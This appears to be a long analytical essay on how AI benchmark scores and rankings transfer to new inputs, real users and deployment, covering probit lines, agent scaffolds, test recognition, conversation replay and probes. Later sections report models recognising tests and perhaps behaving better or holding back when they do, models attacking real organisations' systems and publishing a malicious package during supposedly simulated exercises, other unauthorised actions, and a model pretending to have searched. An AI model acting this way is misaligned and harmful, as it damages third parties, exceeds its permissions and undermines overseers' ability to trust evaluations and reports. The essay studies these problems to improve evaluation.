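$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + b$$

With a slope of $a=1$ and an offset of $b=-0.5$, a model at 90% falls to about 78%, and one at 80% falls to about 63%. The gap between them widens from 10 points to 15, even though it stays the same on the probit scale. Similarly, in the ImageNet results, the best model lost 10.7 points and AlexNet lost 12.5, but each lost about a third of a unit on the probit scale.

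Recht and colleagues sketch one way in which such a line could arise. Give each model a single skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and suppose the model is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. If difficulty under P follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_P$ and variance $\sigma_P^2$, averaging over the images gives

$$\mathrm{acc}_P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu_P}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_P^2}}\right)$$

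The same formula holds for Q, with its own mean and variance. Eliminating $s$ from the two equations gives a straight line with

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{1+\sigma_P^2}{1+\sigma_Q^2}}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_P-\mu_Q}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_Q^2}}$$

A slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5 then mean that the images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as before. Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation. It also assumes that a single number describes a model's skill, which isn't true of models A and B in the made-up benchmark, because A is better at coding and B at law. If it were true, B could never overtake A, however hard the questions became.

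Real models also scatter around the line. Suppose the accuracies of a group of models on Q have a standard deviation of 8 points. With an $R^2$ of 0.996, models typically miss the line by 0.5 points, so a model with a predicted lead of 4 points will almost certainly stay ahead, and one with a predicted lead of 1 point will lose it about 8% of the time. With an $R^2$ of 0.88, the typical miss is 2.8 points, and even a 4-point lead disappears about 15% of the time. (These figures assume that the misses are independent and follow a bell curve.)

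The relation can also weaken as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares accuracy on the original ImageNet labels with accuracy on a new set of labels. The two accuracies had a strong linear relation among the weaker half of the models, but were less closely related among the stronger half. Several of the strongest models agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did, so a higher score on the original labels may partly have come from matching their mistakes.

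### Estimating the line without labels

Fitting the line normally requires labelled examples from Q. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates it without labels by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. When accuracies on P and Q fall on a line, so do the rates of agreement, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and offset.

Say one pair of models agrees on 84% of the inputs from P and 69% of those from Q, and another pair agrees on 75% and 57%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5. A model with 90% accuracy on P should therefore get about 78% on Q. Evaluators would use more than two pairs, and would distrust the estimate if the agreement rates didn't fall on a line. In the original experiments, accuracies didn't fall on a clear line in those cases either.

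Like every method that uses no labels from Q, this one must fail for some shifts. In a test with only cats and dogs, swapping the two labels would leave the agreement rates unchanged. The method would then predict no drop in accuracy, even for a nearly perfect model that would now get nearly every answer wrong. It also needs models that make different mistakes, because two copies of the same model would agree even when both were wrong.

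That second requirement is a problem for foundation models, which developers train once on a large body of data and then adjust lightly for particular tasks. Models adjusted from the same starting point tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making them differ: starting the final layer from random values, shuffling the order of the training data, and training each model on a different random tenth of the data. The models were the image model CLIP and two small, older language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. These are the average errors of the predictions, as percentages of the true score:

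| New inputs | Random final layer | Shuffled data | Random tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Sentence pairs from another dataset | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

Only the random final layer reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the models agreed almost as often on Q as on P, so the predicted drop in accuracy was too small. Even the best method can have a relative error of 14.6%, which is almost 9 points if the true accuracy is 60%.

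On language tasks, groups of models that started from different foundation models also worked, so evaluators may be able to use models that others have already trained. Earlier research on images found that models pretrained on different data can have the same accuracy on P but different accuracies on Q.

### When the line breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found several shifts with no clear linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data. The worst case was a task in which models look for tumours in tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove this variation.

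They also proposed a theory of when a line should appear. It models two classes as round clouds of points in a space with $d$ dimensions, and the shift moves the centres of the clouds in a random direction. When $d$ is large, a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction will almost certainly be insensitive to it. The shift then affects accuracy only by changing how far apart and how spread out the clouds are, which multiplies every classifier's probit accuracy by the same factor. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$. The theory predicts a poorer linear fit if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, and an experiment on CIFAR-10 supported this. Adding noise of equal strength in every direction gave an $R^2$ of 0.44, while noise with the same pattern of variation as the images gave 0.93.

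The relation between accuracy on P and accuracy on Q can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the correct label, and corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models that had memorised the corrupted labels, those with higher accuracy on P had lower accuracy on Q. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, despite the misleading clue, and positive but weaker when training stopped before the models had memorised all the corrupted labels. An experiment with coloured handwritten digits gave similar results, but the reversal appeared only at higher levels of noise.

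The likely reason is that a model can't memorise a wrong label using the features that determine the right one, so it has to use nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the task. These may do little harm on P, but a shift can push many of them in the same wrong direction.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose the classifier uses $k$ nuisance features with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size, and the shift pushes against those weights by at least $\gamma$ on average, with independent random variation of size $\sigma$ in each feature. Suppose also that no input is further than $C$ from being reclassified. The shift then lowers an input's score by at least $k\tau\gamma$ on average, and when this exceeds $C$, the probability that the classification flips is at least

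$$1-\exp\left\{-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right\}$$

With $\tau=M=\sigma=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=10$, this is about 12% for 25 nuisance features and more than 99.9% for 100. More training data can make the problem worse because it adds corrupted labels to memorise. In simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised accuracy on P but lowered it on Q.

Such heavy noise is unusual, but misleading clues are common. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. Suppose half the patients have a collapsed lung, 80% of those have a tube, and no one else does. A model that only looks for tubes is right 90% of the time, while a second model that examines the lungs is right 85% of the time. In a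 similar group of patients who haven't been treated yet, there are no tubes, so the first model misses every collapsed lung and its accuracy falls to 50%, while the second model's accuracy stays at 85%.

Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo argue that a benchmark with a clean line can't expose this kind of failure. Models that exploit every correlation in the training data also do well on such a benchmark's new data, so the shift hasn't removed any correlation they depended on. According to Stanford HAI, Salaudeen and Koyejo found that many datasets in two popular collections, DomainBed and WILDS, have a clean line. They recommend that researchers testing robustness to misleading clues prioritize benchmarks without one.

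This doesn't contradict the earlier measurements, but it limits what they imply. Dozens of clean lines show that many of the shifts researchers have studied are of this harmless kind, but the next one may not be. Ordinary noise can also scatter the results, so the absence of a line isn't enough to make a benchmark useful, and evaluators still need to know which clue the shift removes.

### Are rankings safer than scores?

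A line with a positive slope preserves the order of the models, even if every score falls. On the hard edits of MATH problems, for example, the four models above lost between 16 and 28 points but kept their order. The order may be enough to choose the best of several models, but checking whether a model passes an 80% mark requires its score.

Some of the strongest evidence for stable rankings comes from ImageNot, a dataset that Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt designed to resemble ImageNet in size but little else. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that scores were much lower on ImageNot, but six learning algorithms kept their order, and the gains from one to the next were similar on both datasets. Because each algorithm was trained on ImageNot before being tested on it, the result is stronger evidence for rankings of learning methods than for rankings of finished models that go into use without further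 training.

Bommarito (2026), in *SHELF*, tested the stability of rankings against a rule fixed in advance. SHELF is a benchmark of 62,899 documents that language models wrote to fit Library of Congress categories. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models (25 for one task) by how well they handled subjects in SHELF, and compared the order with the order on passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books, and on library catalogue records from LCSHBench. To pass, a task needed a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with both, and a 95% interval entirely above zero. Three of the four tasks had to pass, and all four did:

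| Task | Correlation with Gutenberg ranking | Correlation with LCSHBench ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Classify documents by subject | 0.870 | 0.765 |
| Retrieve documents on a subject | 0.813 | 0.898 |
| Group documents by subject | 0.916 | 0.950 |
| Decide whether two documents share a subject | 0.907 | 0.942 |

Bommarito already knew the approximate classification results when setting the rule, so only the other three tasks tested real predictions. Those tasks reuse the same documents and labels, so they count as fewer than three independent tests.

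Scores carried over poorly. A simple classifier trained on SHELF scored 0.88 there, on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.32 on the Gutenberg passages. A classifier trained on Gutenberg scored 0.21 on the catalogue records, even though people wrote both, so machine-written text was not the only cause.

Two test sets can have a high rank correlation and still order many pairs of models differently. For classification, the SHELF and LCSHBench results imply opposite orders for about 18% of all pairs of models. Very weak models also raise the correlation, because they rank last on every test set. When Bommarito removed three of them, the correlation fell from 0.765 to 0.655, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.93. Zheng and Yang similarly found few reversals among all pairs of models from different families, but many among pairs with nearly equal scores.

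Both comparisons kept the task the same. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when benchmarks test the same use in different ways. Their tool takes a description of a use, such as "solving puzzles", and finds relevant items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark collections. For uses that already had a dedicated test, they ranked eight models twice, once on that test and once on the items the tool found. They kept only uses whose items people had judged at least partially relevant on average.

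Agreement varied widely, and for some uses the order was partly reversed. On questions about Hinduism, the best models on a multiple-choice test were nearly the worst on items that asked them to complete a passage. Diddee and colleagues identified three causes:

- The format or grading changed, as it did for Hinduism.
- The benchmarks understood the skill differently. One "puzzle" item asked about the colours of objects on a desk, while another asked for help with a crossword.
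- One benchmark asked for a direct solution and another put the skill in a practical context, such as a job interview about code.

Part of the disagreement may be noise. Diddee and colleagues compared the ranking from the items they had found with the ranking from an equally small sample of the dedicated test. Their baseline compared a small sample of the dedicated test with the whole test. Rankings agree more easily in that comparison, so some gap would appear even if the found items and the dedicated test measured the same skill. For this reason, they report a check with samples of equal size. With eight models, a few close scores can also change the ranking considerably.

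Still, the contrast with SHELF is plausible. Rankings carry over best when the new test uses the same task and grading, and when the models differ widely in ability. A shared label such as "reasoning" or "programming" is much weaker evidence that a ranking will carry over. When the tool searched for tasks that involve writing a function, 87% of the items it found for Python were relevant, but only 10% of those for Go. A ranking for "programming" may therefore mostly reflect performance in Python.

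### The same questions under a different set-up

Results can also change when the questions stay the same. Every divergence between the old and new inputs is then zero, and no reweighting of the items can predict the change. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) examined several ways to make an evaluation more efficient in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*. They ran three models on about 2,000 text questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and about 2,000 questions with images from a related test, BBQ-V.

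Processing more questions at once changed accuracy by at most 0.35 points. Storing the models' weights with 8 bits per number instead of 16 changed accuracy by at most 0.75 points but used more energy in every case. Using 4 bits lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.05 points in five of the six combinations of model and test.

The damage also fell on different questions for different models. Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning that the text doesn't contain enough information to identify the person in question, and the other half are clear:

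| Model | BBQ accuracy at 16 bits | At 4 bits | Change on ambiguous questions | Change on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 91.8% | 84.75% | +0.3 points | −14.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.9% | 84.45% | −9.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 87.2% | 83.0% | −7.2 points | −1.2 points |

Gemma's lead over Qwen2.5 shrank from 2.9 points to 0.3 when the models ran at 4 bits instead of 16. Relative to Qwen2.5, Gemma gained 9.4 points on ambiguous questions but lost 14.6 on clear ones. A ranking measured at 16 bits may therefore not apply to a company that runs the models at 4 bits, and the effect depends on its mix of questions.

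El Kady and colleagues tested models on five different selections of half the questions and five of about an eighth. Accuracy, bias and reasoning quality all varied more across the smaller selections, for every model and both tests. On the image questions, Qwen3's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the larger selections and 2.9 points across the smaller ones, almost as large as its 3.45-point lead over Qwen2.5 on the full test.

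## What changes when real users and environments replace the test?

In most of these comparisons, researchers chose the new questions and knew roughly what they were changing. Once a model is in use, its users choose the questions, and the model may work on live databases and websites that no test set contains. It may also behave differently because it can distinguish a test from real use.

### New users, new places and later months

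WildChat is a public collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 and shared in return for free access. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided 479,000 of the English conversations by time, user and place. This gave 12 consecutive periods of equal size, which they call months; eight groups of users, based on how early each user first appeared and how often they wrote; and nine places, such as California, Moscow and Tokyo.

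They fine-tuned three small open models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on 27 training sets from these slices, which gave 81 models. Each model then answered requests from a later month, another user group or another place. GPT-4o compared its answers with those of the same base model fine-tuned on data from the target slice, excluding the test requests. For each of 100 requests in each of 192 settings, GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie.

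They measured the shift with a score called MAUVE, clustering the embeddings of the requests and comparing how often each cluster occurs in P and in Q. The comparison uses the KL divergence of each distribution from mixtures of the two, $\lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. Every mixture includes all the clusters found in P or Q, so the divergence stays finite even if a cluster occurs in only one of them. MAUVE ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means no measurable difference.

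| What changed | Settings | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples from the whole collection had a MAUVE of 0.96, so all three shifts were real.

The average "loss" of 73% in the paper's abstract means that the model with the older or foreign training data lost an average of 73% of these head-to-head comparisons, not that its scores fell by 73%. A model whose answers always deserved 80 points out of 100 would lose every comparison with a model whose answers always deserved 81.

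For shifts in time, the disadvantage was modest, at 44% lost against 37% won. It tended to grow with the delay between training and testing, but the effect of a longer delay is probably small, because the loss rates had a standard deviation of about 5 points across settings, which is what chance alone would produce with 100 requests per setting.

MAUVE poorly predicted how much the shift hurt performance. It showed slightly less shift between user groups than between months, but the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. The choice of opponent may partly explain this. In the time settings, the opponent trained on all months up to the target month, so the two training sets overlapped. In the other settings, it trained only on the target group or place.

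A win rate of 1% or 2% is still surprisingly low. Better training data in some groups can't explain it, because every pair of groups appears in both directions, and a difference in data quality that lowers the win rate in one direction would raise it in the other. Repetition might explain some of it. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent variations of the same template, so the opponent may have trained on near-copies of the test requests. Language may matter too, since one of their typical requests from Paris was in French despite the English filter.

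These results apply most directly to a small model that a company fine-tunes on its own users' requests and then offers to different users. They measure how much better it would have been to train on the new users' data. They don't show how much worse a large general-purpose model becomes when its users change. They also depend on the preferences of a single AI judge.

### What an agent's score depends on

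An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a command line. A scaffold, or harness, is the software that supplies the tools, returns their results and decides when the agent should stop. An agent's score therefore depends on the scaffold, the tools and the environment as well as the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a system learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with a proprietary harness and 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one.

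Long tasks can also magnify small differences between a test environment and a live one. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the agent can't recover from a mistake. If each step succeeds 99% of the time in the test, the agent completes the task 37% of the time. If that per-step rate drops to 98% in live use, the completion rate falls to 13%.

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, collected evidence of such effects from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for agents that help to maintain industrial equipment, and from work that builds on it. The first row below comes from an experiment with 2,420 runs on electrical transformers, and the others come from PHMForge, a set of 99 scenarios about predicting equipment faults:

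| What changed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent plans and checks its steps | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Equipment, from bearings to motors | 84.1% | 42.7% |
| Wording, from precise requests to vague ones | 80.6% | 48.6% |
| Specialised tools removed | 80.8% | 25% |

The 99 scenarios cover eight kinds of equipment, about a dozen each, so the gap between bearings and motors is imprecise. Still, the agent's score fell by 32 points after a change of wording that any human operator might make.

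Patel and colleagues propose judging leaderboards by predictive validity, which is the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. They suggest three tests, in order of increasing shift:

- Held-out scenarios: rank the agents on a random part of the benchmark and check the order on the rest.
- Transfer between subsets: rank them on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and check the order on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
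- Perturbed scenarios: reword requests, rename equipment, shift dates or add irrelevant details, without changing the task.

If the rank correlation is below 0.85 on at least two of the three, they would count that as evidence for their view that leaderboard rankings don't transfer. They haven't run this study yet. The closest result is from a 149-team competition with a public leaderboard and a hidden final test. Among 20 teams on the planning track, the public and hidden rankings had a correlation of 0.69, and average scores were 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. Among 13 teams on the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45.

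Noise also lowers correlations, so a correlation below 0.85 doesn't show that the shift changed the order. If the public and hidden rankings each have a reliability of 0.7 (the expected correlation between two repetitions of the same test), they would correlate at only about 0.7 even if the agents' relative abilities were the same on both. Such noise is plausible on the planning track, where the 20 teams had only eight different public scores. A fair test would compare the correlation under shift with the correlation between two equally large samples of the original tasks.

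A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't by itself put individual agents in order. For that, Patel and colleagues suggest a score for each agent $c$:

$$PV(c) = \alpha\,\bar Y_c - \beta\,\sigma_c - \gamma\,\mathrm{IQR}_c$$

Here $\bar Y_c$ is the agent's average benchmark score, $\sigma_c$ is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and $\mathrm{IQR}_c$ is the interquartile range of its scores on single scenarios. The weights and the form of the equation are not settled. The last term would need changing for scenarios that an agent either passes or fails, because $\mathrm{IQR}_c$ would be 1 for agents that pass between 25% and 75% of the scenarios and 0 for all others. An agent that passes 20% would therefore escape the penalty.

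All three tests also use only benchmark data. Patel and colleagues have no data that connect rankings to results at work, such as how often operators override an agent or whether equipment fails less often. Benchmarks built from real projects resemble that work more closely. GDPval v2, which OpenAI describes in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), uses long workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting and finance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. That gain could reflect better work for clients, but the benchmark doesn't record what happens when someone relies on the output. Checking whether clients get better results would require outcomes for several agents doing comparable work. If companies deploy only the agents that score best, nobody can tell whether the others would have done just as well.

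### Tests that a model can recognise

A model's behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use if it can tell them apart. Let P be the distribution of test conversations and Q that of real ones. A detector labels a conversation "test" if it belongs to some set $S$ and "real" otherwise. If half the conversations are tests, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 P(S) + \tfrac12\,[1-Q(S)] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,[P(S)-Q(S)]$$

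The best detector chooses $S$ to make the last bracket as large as possible, and that maximum is the total variation distance. Hence

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = 2\times(\text{best possible accuracy}) - 1$$

If a detector can tell tests from real conversations 75% of the time, the total variation distance between them is at least 0.5. The worst-case error in real conversations (Q) is the error in tests (P) plus this distance. The bound therefore guarantees very little, since a model that misbehaves in 1% of tests could misbehave in 51% of real conversations without contradicting it.

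This doesn't mean that the model behaves worse in real use. One possible detector labels a case "real" if the model misbehaves and "test" if it doesn't. The actual difference in misbehaviour, $R_Q - R_P$, determines how much better this detector does than guessing. But total variation depends on the best possible detector, which may rely on something irrelevant. A file called solution.py can reveal a coding test even if the model would write the same code under any other name. A detector that fails also proves little, because a better one might succeed.

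*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured evaluation awareness, which it defines as the ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, in 12 language models. Each model read transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from live use. Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for each model, because a fixed set could understate a model's ability.

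They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. An AUROC also implies a minimum total variation distance. If no threshold gives a detector an advantage $P(S)-Q(S)$ greater than $J$, its AUROC can't exceed $1-(1-J)^2/2$, so

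$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \ge 1-\sqrt{2\,(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}$$

For 0.76 and 0.89 this gives at least 0.31 and 0.53.

The choice of transcripts accounts for some of this. Agents produced 44% of the real transcripts but only 24% of the test transcripts, so a detector using only this difference would have an advantage of 0.20. Scores also depended on which model wrote the transcript, which explained 11% of their variation. In a separate experiment, all the judges rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Li and colleagues partly correct for this, but they also have to assume that the models answer honestly.

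The difference was much larger in OpenAI's own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations from ChatGPT and several kinds of test. Monitors also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario.

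| Conversations | Called a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The total variation distance between any of these tests and real use is therefore at least 0.94. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, to identify tests. Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

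### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every mathematics test when asked, but its reasoning rarely mentioned oversight while it was solving the problems. Recognising a test when asked, thinking about it unprompted and acting on it are different things. A simple model separates them. Let $u$ be the share of tests that a model treats as tests, and $v$ the share of real conversations that it treats as tests. Let $r_1$ be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test and $r_0$ its rate otherwise. If the two kinds of conversation are alike in every other respect,

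$$R_{\text{use}} - R_{\text{test}} = (u-v)\,(r_0-r_1)$$

Suppose a model classifies 90% of tests and 5% of real conversations as tests, and misbehaves 1% of the time when it makes that classification and 4% of the time otherwise. It would then misbehave in 1.3% of tests and 3.85% of real conversations. If the classification had no effect on its behaviour, the two rates would be equal, however accurately it identified tests.

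Detection studies provide evidence about $u$ and $v$, but to estimate $r_0-r_1$, researchers have to change whether the model treats a task as a test while keeping the task the same. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Transformer, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, 2025). The model had called out or refused a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed internal features connected with fake or suspicious content, it mentioned being tested much less often. In some cases it also misbehaved more, though it remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models. Recognizing tests therefore seems to explain part of its good results, but suppressing those features may also have made it less suspicious in general.

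Later results are mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. Even if behaviour differs little when a model says it is being tested, silent recognition could have a larger effect. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2 could identify almost every conversation as a test when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in only 27%. If it silently recognised many of the others, comparing conversations that mention a test with those that don't would mostly compare recognised tests with each other.

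The problem is growing as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but performed similarly on most alignment tests. If models behave better when they recognise a test, similar scores could hide a decline in how they behave otherwise. Mowshowitz also suspects that the new model sensed it was being tested and held back on some biology tests, deliberately or not. Its uneven results fit that explanation, but the model may just be weak in some areas. Telling which explanation is right would require results from the same tasks when the model doesn't suspect a test.

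OpenAI added a similar warning to its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), six days after release. The change log notes that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When the "simulation" was real

A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test, because actions in a simulation harm no one. In the formula above, $r_1$ would then be higher than $r_0$, and the test would overstate misbehaviour in ordinary use. But the model may also mistake a real situation for a test and do real harm.

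Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a prepared system to find hidden information. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They were running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released models, as is usual in such tests.

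The models made different mistakes. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally damaged its intended target, tried eight times to end the task, and then attacked someone else's machine. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026) reports that the model considered the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1% of its reasoning blocks. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it described the machine as a target made for the challenge in 79% of its answers. In the other 21%, it accepted that the machine was real but thought it was part of the challenge. Because the model gave these answers after the attack, they only suggest what it believed at the time.

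Other models noticed evidence that they had reached real systems but decided they were still in a test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test environments* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system, but in two it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then concluded that it was still in a simulation, taking the date, 2026, as one sign of this. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 real targets but eventually stopped by itself.

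A false belief about the setting can't explain every unauthorised action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol also took unauthorised actions in tests by the institute, which hadn't explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet. Anthropic blames its own incidents on poor operational security, motivated reasoning and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

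These cases also show that comparing prompts can miss the most important shift. The instructions would have been the same in a correctly isolated exercise. Only the network connection was different, and it determined whether an attack had a real victim. A description of P for an agent therefore has to include the systems the agent can reach.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar events and found no others as severe. That is reassuring about those transcripts, but dividing the four incidents by 481 million would not give a useful estimate of risk, because most of those runs may never have had a chance to attack a real system.

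### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can make a test more like real use by building it from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the share of replies with each kind to forecast its rate after release. In total, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

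The replayed conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than ordinary tests were. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Replay also predicted how often models would misbehave. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7.

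For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its overall score was no better. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. Because nobody knows before release which categories will change, replay is more useful as a warning of changes than as a replacement for the previous model's rates.

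The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A total variation distance of only 0.0003 between two sets of conversations is enough to allow this difference, so sets that are almost impossible to tell apart can still differ greatly in the rate of a rare failure.

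To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own later conversations. Since this replay used the right user messages, any remaining difference from the model's real behaviour had to come from the replay software or its tools. The largest errors came mainly from this difference, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

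Tool use is especially difficult to replay, because a search or command may return something different the second time, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the same date, past tool results and read-only access to some services. GPT-5.4 then compared pairs of real and simulated runs. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean GPT-5.4 was guessing, although a stronger detector might still find differences.

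Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public dataset. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 64% of the time. This makes it useful even though its conversations are two or three years old, but it is a weak basis for choosing between similar models. The private data also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

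Finding very rare failures requires replaying far more conversations. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the oversampling. This could help with rare situations that already occur in the old conversations. It can't reveal a failure that depends on a tool no earlier model had, because the old conversations contain no uses of that tool.

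## When does a probe reading survive a change of inputs?

Developers also monitor models in use, because no replay can cover everything users will do. A probe needs little extra compute for this, since it uses activations the model already computes. Developers train the probe on one set of inputs, P, and then run it on whatever users send, Q. As with a benchmark, a shift from P to Q can make the measured error rate inaccurate. It can also make the probe worse at detection, because training fitted its weights to P.

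### What a probe learns

To train a probe, researchers collect inputs with and without some property, run the model on them and record the activations at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an older open model that several of the studies below used, this gives 4,096 numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Averaging over the tokens, or taking only the last one, gives a single list of numbers $x$ for each input. Logistic regression then finds weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that bring the score

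$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

close to 1 for inputs with the property and close to 0 for the others. Finally, the researchers choose a threshold, and the probe flags every input that scores above it.

Nothing in this procedure singles out the property itself. If something else also differs between the two groups, weights that detect it will fit the training data just as well. (Whether the model uses what a probe finds is a separate question.)

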